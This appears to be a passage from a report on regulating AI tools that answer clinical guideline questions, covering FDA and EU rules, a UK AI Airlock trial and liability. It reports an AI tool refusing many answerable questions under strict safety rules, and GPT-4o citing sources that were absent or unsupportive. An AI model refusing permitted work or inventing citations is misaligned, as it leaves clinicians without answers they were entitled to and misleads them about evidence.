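The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This matters for guideline tools because guidelines often recommend one action for a particular patient.

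The European Union has no such exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by an independent body. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. iatroX, which sells a competing tool, reports that a class IIb certification has been announced for Prof. Valmed, a decision support system based on a language model.

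The UK's AI Airlock asked whether retrieval could reduce the risk of hallucination enough to satisfy a regulator. Doctors received questions based on NICE guidance or the BNF and answered them with either SmartGuideline or GPT-4o, without knowing which system they were using. People then checked 436 answers from each system.

| System | Hallucinations | No answer given |
|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version (413 answers) | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
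| SmartGuideline, later version (436 answers) | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| GPT-4o, compared with the later version (436 answers) | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

No hallucinations in 436 answers is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. In 12 of GPT-4o's 23 cases, the information was broadly right but the cited source didn't support it or didn't exist.

The early version's strict safety rules made it refuse many questions it had the information to answer. Even the later version was sensitive to wording. It answered a question about signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

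The risk assessment gave these missing answers the lowest severity score, on the grounds that a doctor can't act on an answer that doesn't exist. But the study counted only missing answers as omissions, not incomplete ones, which made up most of the unsafe answers in Lewis and colleagues' study. The result is therefore better evidence about invented advice than about whether the tool is safe.

Taking part in the Airlock does not mean a product is approved. The program also left open its applicants' most common question, whether their product counts as a medical device. Three of the four developers in the pilot wanted to explore that question, but the MHRA concentrated on problems that other regulators weren't already studying.

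British rules on AI in health care are likely to change. A national commission asked for evidence, and 73% of the 761 respondents didn't think the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026. The government has accepted them all and is introducing monitoring of AI devices throughout their use, as National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports.

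Developers of guideline tools need to know which updates require new approval. Regulators are developing change control plans, in which a developer describes future changes in advance. AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* notes that such plans will need clear boundaries between changes they cover and changes that require a new submission. Replacing a guideline with its new edition leaves the software untouched but can reverse the tool's advice. Requiring approval for every new edition would leave the tool giving outdated advice in the meantime, but requiring none could let a badly extracted table reach doctors unchecked. A plan could allow a new edition once the tool passes a fixed set of test questions, including some on whatever the guideline panel changed.

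### Who answers for an error?

Guideline publishers accept no responsibility for how AI systems use their content. NICE requires products that use its content under the open license to carry a disclaimer to that effect. Under its user agreement, NCCN excludes liability for any harm, including death, and expects clinicians to use their own judgment. This leaves responsibility with the developer, the hospital and the clinician.

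The law has not settled how to divide responsibility among them. Members of the UK's National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to using AI in health care, according to its published minutes. Patient Safety Learning's summary reports that many of those who submitted evidence wanted liability shared according to each party's role, and most wanted professionals to keep responsibility for clinical decisions. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has published guidance on how its indemnity schemes apply when staff use AI.

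Making the clinician responsible is reasonable when the clinician can check the advice. It is less fair when the tool hides what it relied on or leaves out an exception outside the clinician's own field. An error can also begin long before the doctor reads the answer:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The publisher's text contained a mistake | The publisher |
| The index still held a superseded edition | The developer, or the hospital if it runs the index |
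| The search missed the exception | The developer |
| The record lacked the influenza result | The clinician or hospital, or the developer if the tool didn't ask |
| The answer was right, but the doctor ignored it without a good reason | The clinician |

An investigator can tell these cases apart only if the system stored the guideline edition, the retrieved passages, the patient details and the answer as the doctor saw it. A hospital should therefore require these records in its contract with the supplier and, before the tool goes live, test that it can reconstruct an old answer from them.
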